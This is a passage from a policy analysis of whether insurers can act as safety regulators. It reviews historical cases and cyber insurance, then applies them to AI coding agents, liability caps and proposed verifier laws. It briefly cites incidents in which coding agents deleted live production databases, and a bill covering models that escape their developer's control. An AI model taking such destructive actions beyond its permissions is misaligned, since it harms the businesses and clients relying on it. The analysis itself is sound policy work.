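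The device probably explains only part of that fall. The 1999 code required it only for bedrooms in new homes, so most homes went without it for years, and home fires from other causes declined too. The example is also little evidence of insurers' influence, because they had stopped funding UL long before, and UL did its early research on the technology for a government agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

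The insurers' main achievement was to create a competent testing body that kept working after they left. Shops and building inspectors could check for the testing body's mark, so the insurers did not have to inspect every lamp themselves.

### Cars

American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still fund it. The institute crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings. It cannot force manufacturers to change their cars, but many buyers prefer a car with a good rating.

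Trout and colleagues say the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the 20th century. Most of that fall happened before the institute existed, and the institute didn't start rating vehicles' crashworthiness until 1995. Better roads, seat-belt laws and campaigns against drunk driving also saved many lives.

In rollover crashes, people in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 were 27% less likely to be seriously injured or killed than people in cars from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to designs that the institute's ratings prompted. But the institute began rating roof strength in 2009, the same year that the American government doubled its roof-strength requirement for most passenger vehicles. Airbags also improved over the period, so the 27% reduction has several causes.

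The best evidence that the ratings change cars is that manufacturers strengthened the side the institute tested more than the other. In 2012, the institute began crashing the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier. Four years later, it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn the top rating on both. A general trend towards safer cars would not explain the difference between the two sides.

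### Anaesthesia

Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose steeply in the 1970s. In the mid-1980s, their professional society began the closed claims project, in which doctors study insurers' confidential files on finished claims to find out what went wrong. Reviewers of the early files judged that better monitoring could have prevented about a third of the injuries. The profession adopted stricter monitoring standards, and anaesthetists who followed the recommended practices got premium cuts of 15% to 25%.

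Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. They call the project and similar work by other insurers a major reason for the decline.

Independent figures support a large fall, but with different timing. A 2012 review in *The Lancet* by Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues pooled 87 studies from many countries.

| Period | Deaths caused solely by anaesthesia, per million patients | Roughly one in |
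|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 2,800 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 52 | 19,000 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 34 | 29,000 |

About 94% of the fall had happened by the middle period, which began a decade before the closed claims project. The project could have contributed to the fall from 52 to 34, but it cannot have caused the much larger earlier fall. The studies used different definitions and covered different countries, so the exact rates are uncertain.

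The insurers' data cannot settle the question either. Death and permanent brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 32% in the 1990s. That share would fall if anaesthesia became safer, but also if more patients claimed for minor injuries, and claims files do not show how many operations went well.

In 2006, Frederick Cheney and colleagues, who worked on the project, found that the decline in severe claims seemed unrelated to the growing share of claims in which two monitoring devices had been used. They could have missed a benefit, because an injury that a monitor prevents never becomes a claim. But a Danish-led trial with over 20,000 patients, published in 1993, also found that one of these devices, the pulse oximeter, had no clear effect on deaths. Deaths were so rare by then that even a trial this large could have missed a worthwhile improvement.

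The project probably helped doctors see patterns that no single hospital could have found. The premium cuts gave them another reason to act, but anaesthetists also had their patients and their own reputations to protect.

### Nuclear power

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear operators discovered that they had large uninsured losses of their own. Trout and colleagues describe how the industry set up an institute to accredit operators, inspect plants and pool incident reports. A mutual insurer owned by the operators supported the institute and charged safer plants less. Serious incidents then declined sharply.

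The federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, so insurance was again only one influence. But the mutual had an unusual advantage because its members insured one another, which gave each a direct financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors. They also knew the technology well enough to judge it.

### Cyber insurance and the best insurers' results

Cyber insurers ask customers about their security, give discounts for good controls, and require some basic ones. Some insurers also scan customers' systems during the year and warn them about weaknesses.

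The main evidence that insurers' requirements make technology safer is the gap between cyber insurers' loss ratios. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims, here including legal defence costs. Trout and colleagues report that, of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the five with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%, well below the market as a whole. They argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain so large a gap, and that choosing customers carefully, requiring controls and giving advice must also have contributed.

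An insurer can lower its loss ratio without preventing any losses. In this invented example, an insurer with 1,000 customers halves its ratio in three ways.

| What the insurer changes | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio | Total losses, insured or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $5 million | 50% | $5 million |
| It helps customers improve their security | $10 million | $2.5 million | 25% | $2.5 million |
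| It doubles its prices | $20 million | $5 million | 25% | $5 million |
| It drops the riskiest 100 customers | $9 million | $2.25 million | 25% | $5 million |

Only the first change makes anyone safer. In the last case, the riskiest customers still suffer losses, but another insurer or the customers themselves pay for them.

Cyber insurance premiums have risen enough to lower insurers' loss ratios substantially. After a wave of ransomware attacks, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Figures in the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, imply that the average premium per policy rose from about $690 in 2020 to $1,850 in 2022. If an insurer's claims per policy had stayed the same, that increase alone would have cut its loss ratio by more than 60%.

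Both trends have since reversed. By early 2026, American cyber insurers had cut prices for eight quarters in a row, and the market's loss ratio had risen to 53% in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). The credit-rating agency AM Best said insurers would struggle to reverse the rise while prices kept falling. Lower prices were not the only cause of the higher loss ratio, because third-party claims were also increasing.

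Luck also produces a gap, because the best quarter is by definition the insurers with the lowest ratios. Suppose 20 insurers were equally skilled, each with an expected loss ratio of 50%, and chance moved their results with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The best five would still average about 26% and the worst five about 74%. In NAIC's 2024 figures, the best five averaged 24% and the worst five 85%. The real gap is somewhat larger, but it is not obvious how much of it reflects skill.

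Strong results from the same insurers year after year would be better evidence of skill. Trout and colleagues name Beazley and Corvus as specialists that combine low loss ratios with security advice. Beazley had the lowest ratio of the 20 in 2024, at 9%. But that figure excludes policies written through foreign companies, and Beazley did not move a block of American business from an offshore company until 2025. AM Best also warned that individual insurers' cyber results are volatile and that these ratios exclude what reinsurers pay back, according to iTiger's *Chubb remains top US cyber insurer despite premium drop in 2024*.

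The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues see this as a sign that disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims. That is plausible, but insurers that simply avoided hospitals and other frequent targets would also have had fewer and smaller claims.

### The German comparison

A second piece of evidence compares losses, so it seems to avoid the problem of prices. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years for insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy.

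The original source, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025), compares two figures rather than describing a single survey. It takes the 70% from insurance industry figures and compares it with a 250% rise in "the economic impact of cyber crime". The 250% figure appears to come from Bitkom, a German technology association. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, reports in its article *Cyber insurance* (2024) that Bitkom puts the damage from data theft, espionage and sabotage at over €200 billion a year.

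German insurers paid about €180 million in cyber claims in 2023, less than 0.1% of Bitkom's estimate. The estimate can include a stolen design even if no cyber policy would pay for it. The two figures could therefore grow at different rates even if insured and uninsured firms had identical security.

Insurers' selection of careful firms could also account for the whole difference. Only about 5% of German companies have cyber insurance, and many others do not meet insurers' security requirements. Suppose all firms started with equal losses, insurers accepted only the most careful 5%, and losses then rose by 70% at those firms and by 260% at the rest. Losses across the economy would rise by about 250%, even if insurance changed nobody's behaviour.

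Allianz, which sells cyber insurance, credits insurers' prevention services and policyholders' own precautions, many of which insurers require. But Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) quotes an Allianz manager as saying that buyers of cyber insurance "tend to be risk aware". Some of them would presumably have taken the same precautions anyway.

Even if insured firms become more secure, others might not benefit. Allianz Commercial reports that attackers are turning from well-protected large companies to smaller ones. If a criminal gives up on one company and robs another, the first company's insurer saves money, but total losses across the economy may not fall.

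### Which controls go with fewer claims?

Insurers could reduce risk more effectively if they knew which controls worked. The broker Marsh McLennan published the clearest numbers in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), which covers 12 kinds of control that insurers commonly ask for. The broker's researchers compared its claims data with security questionnaires from American and Canadian clients, according to Computer Weekly.

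Automated hardening had by far the strongest link with fewer incidents. It means using software to apply secure settings to servers and other systems, for example by closing unneeded connections. Marsh McLennan (2023) found, to its surprise, that organisations that did this were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that did not.

Those results are correlations. A company that automates its security settings probably has a skilled security team, which prevents attacks in many other ways, so requiring a badly run company to buy hardening software would probably not make it six times safer. The clients also described their own controls, and some descriptions may be inaccurate.

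In a later Marsh McLennan study, organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*. A rehearsal mostly prepares people for what happens after a break-in. It might stop a small incident from becoming serious, but the companies that rehearse may also just be more careful.

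The same study found that phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication cut the likelihood of a breach by 9% compared with the standard kind, according to TechIntelPro. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and attackers can trick people into handing over some kinds of proof more easily than others. An insurer that asks only whether a company uses multi-factor authentication would miss this difference.

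Marsh McLennan also worked with Bitsight, which rates companies' security. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes a comparison of thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that had not. Fourteen of Bitsight's measures correlated significantly with incidents. The comparison relies less on companies' own answers, but it still cannot show what caused the difference, and Bitsight sells the measures.

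Together, these studies make it likely that some controls reduce claims, but they do not show that insurers' requirements caused companies to adopt them. To show that, researchers would need to compare similar companies before and after an insurer imposed a requirement.

Multi-factor authentication is the usual example of a requirement that spread through insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says it became standard because insurers grew nervous about cyber risk in the 2010s. Trout and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about insurers, argue that competition for customers left insurers too weak to insist on it earlier, when it might have lessened the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021. Others demanded it too, including New York's financial regulator, which in 2018 began requiring it at many of the companies it supervises.

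### Are insurers good regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made an influential case for insurers as regulators in 2012. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they say that regulating behaviour takes information about it, expertise and motivation. They argue that government regulators have no general advantage in information and that their pay doesn't depend on results, while insurers collect data on many accidents and lose money when they misjudge a risk. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, adds that competition is central to the argument because it gives insurers a reason to reduce risks.

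Critics reply that cyber insurers have lacked both the information and the right incentives to make their customers safer. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers' efforts largely failed to reduce their customers' overall cyber risk. Most companies did not have to report ransomware and similar attacks, so insurers began with little data on anything except breaches of personal information. As attackers changed their methods, the old data became less useful.

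Because questionnaires revealed little about customers' safeguards, insurers based most premiums on revenue and industry. A company that spent $50,000 on better security might see no change in its premium, so the insurer would get much of the benefit.

Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that competition can discourage insurers from trying to prevent losses. An insurer that demands a thorough inspection may lose the customer to a rival with a short form, and brokers press insurers to keep the process easy. The opposing argument can also be right, but competition rewards an insurer for preventing losses only if customers will accept the inconvenience.

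Reinsurance weakens the incentive further. According to NAIC, cyber insurers passed on 50% to 65% of their global premiums to reinsurers in 2022, usually under agreements to share premiums and claims proportionally. Suppose an insurer spends $100,000 helping customers with security and prevents $150,000 of claims. If it has passed on half its business, it saves only $75,000, less than it spent. Reinsurers can correct this by requiring better controls, and NAIC says the claims data they pool has helped improve underwriting.

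Lawyers can also keep insurers from learning from attacks. Insurers often supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation of an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff say these lawyers sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because an opponent could use the record in court. The insurer may then pay the claim without finding out which safeguard failed.

Law professor Shauhin Talesh reported in 2018 that cyber insurers acted as "compliance managers", helping companies follow privacy laws and respond to breaches. Talesh had attended industry conferences, interviewed people in the business and studied insurers' materials. This help is useful, but a company can meet every deadline for notifying its customers without making the next breach less likely.

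Other insurance scholars question how supporters measure success. Suppose an uninsured industry would have 10 accidents a year. With insurance, companies become less careful and have 14. The insurer then adds retentions and inspections, and the number falls to 11. Its requirements prevented three accidents, but the industry still has one more than it would without insurance, which these critics call damage control rather than regulation.

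Cyber insurance may also lead to more attacks if criminals expect an insurer to pay the ransom. This problem does not arise with accidents, because nobody is seeking a ransom.

The critics have the better evidence so far on cyber insurance. Their argument is weaker as a general rule, because insurers clearly changed the design of cars. Ben-Shahar and Logue are right that an insurer can regulate well when it has better information than the government, but cyber insurers mostly lacked better information.

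### When insurance has improved safety

The cases differ in what insurers could measure, who acted on it and whether insurers worked together.

| | What insurers measured or funded | Who put pressure on companies or doctors | Did insurers work together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Fire-safety tests of products | Insurers, retailers and later building officials | Yes, through UL |
| Cars | Crash tests | Car buyers and regulators | Yes, through IIHS |
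| Anaesthesia | Causes of past injuries | The profession, with help from premium cuts | Yes, by pooling claims |
| Nuclear power | Inspections and incidents | Other operators and the regulator | Yes, through a mutual |
| Cyber security | Mostly answers to questionnaires | Individual insurers and some regulators | Little until 2021 |

Insurers had the clearest effect when they tested the danger directly, for example by measuring what happens to a dummy in a crash. A cyber questionnaire records only what someone wrote about a company's security. The test also has to cover the whole danger, or companies will improve only the part that earns the rating, as the SUV manufacturers did.

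Insurers also needed to share the cost of crash tests. Safer cars reduce every insurer's claims, so a single insurer that paid for the tests would have helped its rivals as much as itself. Insurers avoided this problem by funding the tests together, which also meant that none of them had to lose customers by being stricter than the rest. Major cyber insurers didn't form a company to combine their data until 2021, after the worst ransomware losses.

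Someone besides the insurer usually had to demand safety too. Building codes applied to people who would never have read an insurance policy, and car ratings informed buyers who did not care about insurers' profits. Laws could also create the incentive to improve safety. American workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers pay for injuries through compulsory insurance. Trout and colleagues credit better technology and safety practices, which insurers' inspectors helped to spread.

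Lessons from claims also have to stay useful long enough to act on. A lesson from an anaesthesia claim could protect patients for decades, but one from a cyberattack may be out of date once criminals change their methods.

Finally, insurers need enough bargaining power to refuse a customer. Cyber insurers gained it after 2020, when heavy losses made cover expensive and hard to get. Two years of falling prices have probably weakened it, because a company that dislikes one insurer's security requirements can more easily switch to another.

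## Could underwriting requirements serve as safety standards for coding agents?

Underwriting requirements could push businesses to keep safe backups and limit what their coding agents can access, but they do not yet work as safety standards. Few businesses need AI insurance, and insurers rarely see how a customer has set up its agents. The requirements would do less to improve the agents themselves, because vendors and model providers pay for little of the damage.

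A de facto standard is a requirement that companies meet because they otherwise cannot get insurance, contracts or capital, even though no law imposes it. Many software companies pay for a SOC 2 report, an auditor's review of their security, because large customers will not buy from them without one. An insurer's rule that coding agents must not have access to backups could spread in the same way if five conditions hold:

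- Businesses need the insurance.
- The insurer pays for the loss that the rule would prevent.
- The insurer can check during the year that customers follow the rule.
- Less demanding insurers cannot take its customers.
- The rule reaches the company that can prevent the loss most cheaply.

### Do businesses need AI cover?

Most businesses can operate without insurance for damage caused by coding agents. No law appears to require it, and the standard business terms for Claude Code and Cursor don't either. Lenders often require insurance for the buildings or equipment that secure a loan, but there is no public evidence that they ask about AI agents.

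Clients are more likely to create the need for AI cover. A retailer may require its web agency to hold technology liability cover, and a few years ago any ordinary policy would have been enough. Some of these policies now exclude AI, so a careful retailer has to ask for AI cover specifically. An agency that wants the contract must then buy that cover and accept the insurer's conditions, even if it thinks its coding agent is safe.

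Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI, and about 60% said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. Businesses that want insurance may not buy it, so these figures are weak evidence of how many would accept an insurer's rules. Trout and colleagues also suggest that governments include effective private standards in their purchasing requirements, which would affect suppliers whether or not they wanted insurance.

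### Does the insurer pay for the loss?

An insurer has a financial reason to demand backups only if it would pay for outages that backups would shorten. The booking firm in the earlier example lost $700,000 of its own money when its agent deleted a database. Suppose better backups had let it restore service in 4 hours instead of 60, but restoring the data still cost $100,000.

| | 60-hour outage | 4-hour outage |
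|---|---|---|
| Firm's own loss | $700,000 | $140,000 |
| Payment from a cyber policy that covers system failure | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Payment from a cyber policy that requires a break-in | $0 | $0 |

With the 12-hour waiting period and $50,000 retention from the earlier example, good backups save $450,000 for the insurer that covers system failure and nothing for the other insurer. If the firm had a 5% chance of such an accident each year, the first insurer could offer a discount of up to $22,500 a year for good backups.

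AI exclusions make insurers less useful as safety regulators, because an insurer that excludes AI has no AI claims to prevent or learn from. Under silent cover, where the policy does not mention AI, the insurer bears some of the loss, but it will not ask applicants about a risk it has not noticed. An insurer that sells performance guarantees has a reason to improve an agent's average accuracy, but that may have little to do with whether the agent deletes a live database.

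### Can the insurer see what the customer does?

A developer can switch off an approval rule in seconds. If this happens at a random time and nobody notices until the next inspection, the rule stays off for an average of six months with yearly inspections, about six weeks with quarterly inspections, and half a day with an automatic check every night.

Cyber insurers already scan some customers' systems during the year, but mainly for weaknesses that an intruder could use. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, reviewed 357 public AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. Hinton reports that standard security controls would not have helped in 329 of them (92%) and would have helped only partly in the other 28. Multi-factor authentication, for example, can confirm who is using a system, but not whether an authorised agent is making a sensible decision.

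The share is probably lower for coding agents. Kenneally's review covered every kind of AI incident, including those with no safeguard equivalent to a backup, such as a lawyer's invented citation. A narrower access key, which is an ordinary security measure, would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But an insurer needs access to the customer's settings, or software that reports on them, to check whether a key is narrow and whether the agent can reach the backups.

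Customers have reason to refuse to share this data, because the insurer could also use it to reject a claim. The policy could limit that use. For example, the insurer might agree to warn the customer when a safeguard is off and to reduce a payment only if the customer ignores the warning for two weeks.

A cheaper method for the insurer is to make the safeguard a condition of the policy and check it only after an accident. But a customer who has forgotten the condition then finds out too late to prevent the loss.

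### Can less demanding insurers take the customers?

At present, customers can avoid one insurer's safety requirements by switching to another insurer. Suppose one insurer charges $45,000 a year and requires safeguards that cost the customer another $20,000. A rival underestimates the risk, charges the same premium and requires no safeguards. The customer saves $20,000 by switching, and the rival discovers its mistake only when claims arrive.

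That could take years. If the rival's main risk is a faulty update that happens once every five years on average, the rival has a 51% chance of going three years without one (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Until one happens, the rival will look more efficient than the careful insurer.

Reinsurers could raise the minimum standards that insurers require. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers encourage insurers to recognise certain standards, and possibly treat them as a minimum for insurability. A reinsurer's rule would affect the customers of every insurer that the reinsurer backs, although an insurer could look for a more lenient reinsurer.

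American insurers cannot safely agree among themselves to refuse customers who fail a standard, because their exemption from federal competition law does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), several states accused insurers and reinsurers of working together to force changes to general liability policies, and the US Supreme Court let some of the boycott claims proceed. Insurers can share loss data and pay for joint tests with much less legal risk, as long as each decides for itself whom to insure.

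### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should generally bear its cost. With coding agents, the company that can do this most cheaply varies by safeguard.

| Safeguard | Who can usually provide it most cheaply | What that company stands to lose without it |
|---|---|---|
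| Backups the agent cannot reach | Customer | Its own data and income, and its clients' claims |
| Access keys limited to one task | Customer, if the cloud host offers them | The same |
| A delay before deletions become permanent | Cloud host | Little, if its terms limit its liability |
| Blocking rules that always work | Vendor | Usually no more than a year's fees |
| A model that asks before deleting things | Model provider | A year's fees, or often nothing if it has no contract with the customer |

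For example, if 10,000 customers each spent $2,000 protecting themselves against instant deletion, they would spend $20 million in total. A cloud host might spend $200,000 to add a deletion delay for all of them. Railway made such a change after the PocketOS accident, but publicity prompted it, not an insurer.

An insurer can influence the customer directly, because the customer signs the policy and controls the agent's permissions and the backups. Influencing the vendor is harder. If the vendor's liability to a customer is capped at $24,000, the vendor's insurer saves at most $24,000 by preventing that customer's $1.5 million accident. A copyright claim under the vendor's uncapped indemnity could cost the same insurer millions, so the insurer has more reason to ask about copied code than about deleted databases.

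The customer's insurer has more to lose from a deletion, but it cannot redesign the agent, and the same cap limits any claim it brings against the vendor. If the insurer's policy also excludes failures of the underlying model, the insurer has no financial reason to care how the model behaves, and the customer bears a loss that only the model provider could have prevented.

Insurers could still influence vendors the way they influenced car makers. They could jointly pay for tests of popular coding agents, publish how often each one makes a forbidden deletion, and charge customers less for using the safer ones. A 10% discount on a $5,000 premium would save a customer $500 a year, more than twice the price of a $20-a-month subscription. A vendor with a dangerous agent would lose sales no matter how low its liability cap was. This seems the most promising way for insurers to make the agents themselves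 safer.

### What do model providers insure?

Anthropic filed a registration statement on October 26, 2026, before a planned sale of shares. In it, the company disclosed that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

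Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how much cover Anthropic has. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement is more informative because it was an actual expense. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities and the rising cost of insuring directors.

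The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims ("self insurance"), according to two people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. No public document appears to show which safeguards OpenAI's insurers require.

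Anthropic could easily pay for ordinary accidents without insurance. It has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), although it has promised to spend far more than that on computing. The booking firm lost $1.5 million, so if Anthropic refused to pay, the reason would be its contract and not a lack of money. More insurance would therefore do little to make Anthropic prevent deletions, while a higher liability cap would make each deletion more expensive for it.

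### Shavell's argument about companies that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained why companies with few assets take too little care. A company that can lose only what it owns ignores any harm beyond that amount. If it spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), the harm is h and its assets are A, it will try to minimise

x + p(x) × min(h, A)

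Suppose a web agency has $100,000 of assets, and its coding agent has a 5% chance each year of making a mistake that costs the agency's clients $1 million. Separate accounts and approval rules would cut that chance to 1% but cost $20,000 a year.

| Expected yearly cost | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to clients | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| What the agency would pay | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |

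The safeguards are worth twice their cost, but the agency would lose $16,000 a year by adopting them. It also has little reason to buy insurance, because a $50,000 premium would protect it from an average loss of only $5,000, and most of the benefit would go to its clients.

Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the law required $1 million of cover and the insurer could see the safeguards, it might charge $50,000 without them and $10,000 with them, plus expenses. The agency would then spend $20,000 on safeguards to save $40,000 in premiums. But the required limit has to be high enough. With only $250,000 of cover, the safeguards would cut the insurer's expected claims by $10,000 and the agency's own expected payments by $4,000, which together are less than the $20,000 cost.

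If the insurer cannot see whether the agency uses safeguards, it has to charge the same premium with or without them. The agency's own $100,000 is no longer at risk, so it has even less reason to be careful than without insurance. Clients would be more certain of compensation, but accidents could become more common. Lawmakers should therefore make sure that insurers can monitor coding agents before making the insurance compulsory.

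A liability cap affects a rich vendor much as a lack of assets affects a poor one. In the formula, the cap replaces A, so a vendor worth billions has reason to act as if no customer could lose more than $24,000. Compulsory insurance would not change this, because a liability insurer pays only what the vendor legally owes.

A very large accident could put even Anthropic in the agency's position. If a faulty update caused $1.5 million of damage at each of 100,000 customers, the total would be $150 billion, more than the company has on hand. If Anthropic's liability to each customer were capped at $24,000 and courts enforced the caps, it would owe at most $2.4 billion.

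### Checklists, outdated rules and conflicts of interest

Critics of cyber insurance would expect companies to meet an insurer's requirements on paper and change little else. A company can have a written approval policy while its developers approve every agent request without reading it. Insurers can reduce this problem by testing whether the safeguards work. An inspector could ask the agent to delete a dummy database, or ask the company to restore its real database from a backup that afternoon. Companies will still prepare for tests they can predict, so inspectors should vary them.

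Requirements also go out of date. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, it would be eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. A test designed for short jobs could miss mistakes that an agent makes after many hours of work. Some rules last much longer than any test. Backups that an agent cannot reach and access keys that cannot delete anything are useful however capable the agent is. Insurers can make such limits permanent and revise their tests every few months, as AIUC does with its standard.

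AIUC's conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, because it both certifies agents and arranges their insurance. Firms like AIUC usually earn a commission on the policies they sell, so a strict test could reduce AIUC's sales long before a lax one led to claims. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before 2008, when they gave high ratings to risky bonds while collecting fees from the banks that issued them.

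The insurers behind AIUC's policies can stop working with it if it certifies dangerous agents, but they are slow to do so when claims are rare. Separating testing from insurance would be more reliable. Underwriters Laboratories became a trusted testing body partly because it did not sell insurance. AIUC could keep writing the standard while a firm with no stake in the insurance ran the tests and decided which agents passed.

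### Licensed verifiers

Several American lawmakers want private organisations to check AI systems under government supervision. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the approach, traces it to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Governments would set the safety goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways of meeting them.

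The main advocate is Fathom, a non-profit that employs one of Trout's co-authors. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a version in which companies would volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care in exchange for some protection from liability. California's SB 813 originally proposed this exchange, but legislators weakened the protection twice.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect if a certified vendor is sued |
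|---|---|
| March 2025 | The vendor is immune from the claim |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the vendor took reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise |
| Law signed in September 2026 | The court considers the audit as evidence, but it does not decide the case |

The first two rows come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) and the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. The state has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for the verifiers. Nobody has to use a verifier, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

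The weaker protection is better for safety because the original bill would have removed a certified vendor's liability for covered harm, leaving its insurer with no claims to prevent. But companies now have less reason to volunteer. Legal protection was never a large reward for vendors of coding agents, because their contracts already protect them from most customers' claims. They are more likely to seek approval because large customers ask for it.

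California's law also addresses the conflict between testing and selling. The state must consider whether a verifier is independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may charge them a market rate but may not accept payment that depends on the result. If AIUC applied to become a verifier, the state would have to decide whether commissions on insurance for agents that pass count as such payment.

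BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. The state has yet to write the criteria, so they could still be strict. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards more audits being required or expected.

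Other states have done less. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April, and Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme (Fathom, 2026). A bill in the Minnesota Legislature proposed a licence for verifiers.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make checks compulsory for the largest AI developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with sponsors from both parties. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verifiers could lose their licence if a model they approved turned out to be unsafe, unless they showed that they had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

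The bill would do little about ordinary accidents with coding agents, because it covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a faulty update led an agent to delete $2 billion worth of data, lawyers could argue over whether the agent had escaped control.

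An earlier draft would also have protected the verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. That would have given them less reason to be careful, although the threat of losing a licence might have made up for it. An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that voluntary state programmes suit everyday risks such as unreliable business agents, while catastrophic risks need compulsory checks. If lawmakers accept that division, most damage by coding agents will fall under the voluntary programmes, which will depend heavily on what customers and insurers demand.

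### Compulsory insurance

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend compulsory insurance for certain AI applications and strict liability for some AI harms. With insurance alone, victims would still have to prove that someone was careless. They also propose wider use of punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to deal with catastrophes too large to insure. For example, a court might make a developer pay extra for a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, so that the developer pays for some of that risk while it still has the money.

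For coding agents, Shavell's argument suggests that a legal insurance requirement should start with small agencies and contractors that give agents access to clients' live systems, since they are the least able to pay for the damage. But insurers would first have to sell suitable cover at a price these firms can afford. Otherwise, the law would drive small firms out of the work or leave them with cheap policies that exclude the main risk.

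Trout and colleagues suggest covering catastrophes through a mutual insurer owned by the developers of the most advanced models, along with catastrophe bonds and government support. Each member would have a financial reason to inspect the others, as in the nuclear industry. But three companies supply most of the market. If they shared losses equally, a $60 billion accident would cost each $20 billion, so the mutual would spread the risk much less than one with dozens of members.

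### Incident reports and shared claims data

Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, modeled on American rules for cyberattacks. Those rules require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, or important to investors. A similar rule would not cover most accidents with coding agents. PocketOS, for example, was a private start-up, and a large company could lose a database without the loss mattering to its investors.

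Their proposal for voluntary, anonymous reports to NIST would probably catch more. It follows NASA's aviation reporting system, which collects reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others. The American aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations they report promptly. Businesses would need a comparable promise that clients and insurers could not use their reports against them.

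Insurers could start collecting incident data without a new law. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared incident database, a standard way of classifying incidents, and detailed technical reports as a condition of settling major claims. For coding agents, it would help even to ask on the claim form whether an agent issued the command, whether a person approved it, which credentials the agent used, and how long the business took to restore its data. To calculate an accident rate, insurers would also need the number of agent sessions across all their customers, including those that never made a claim.
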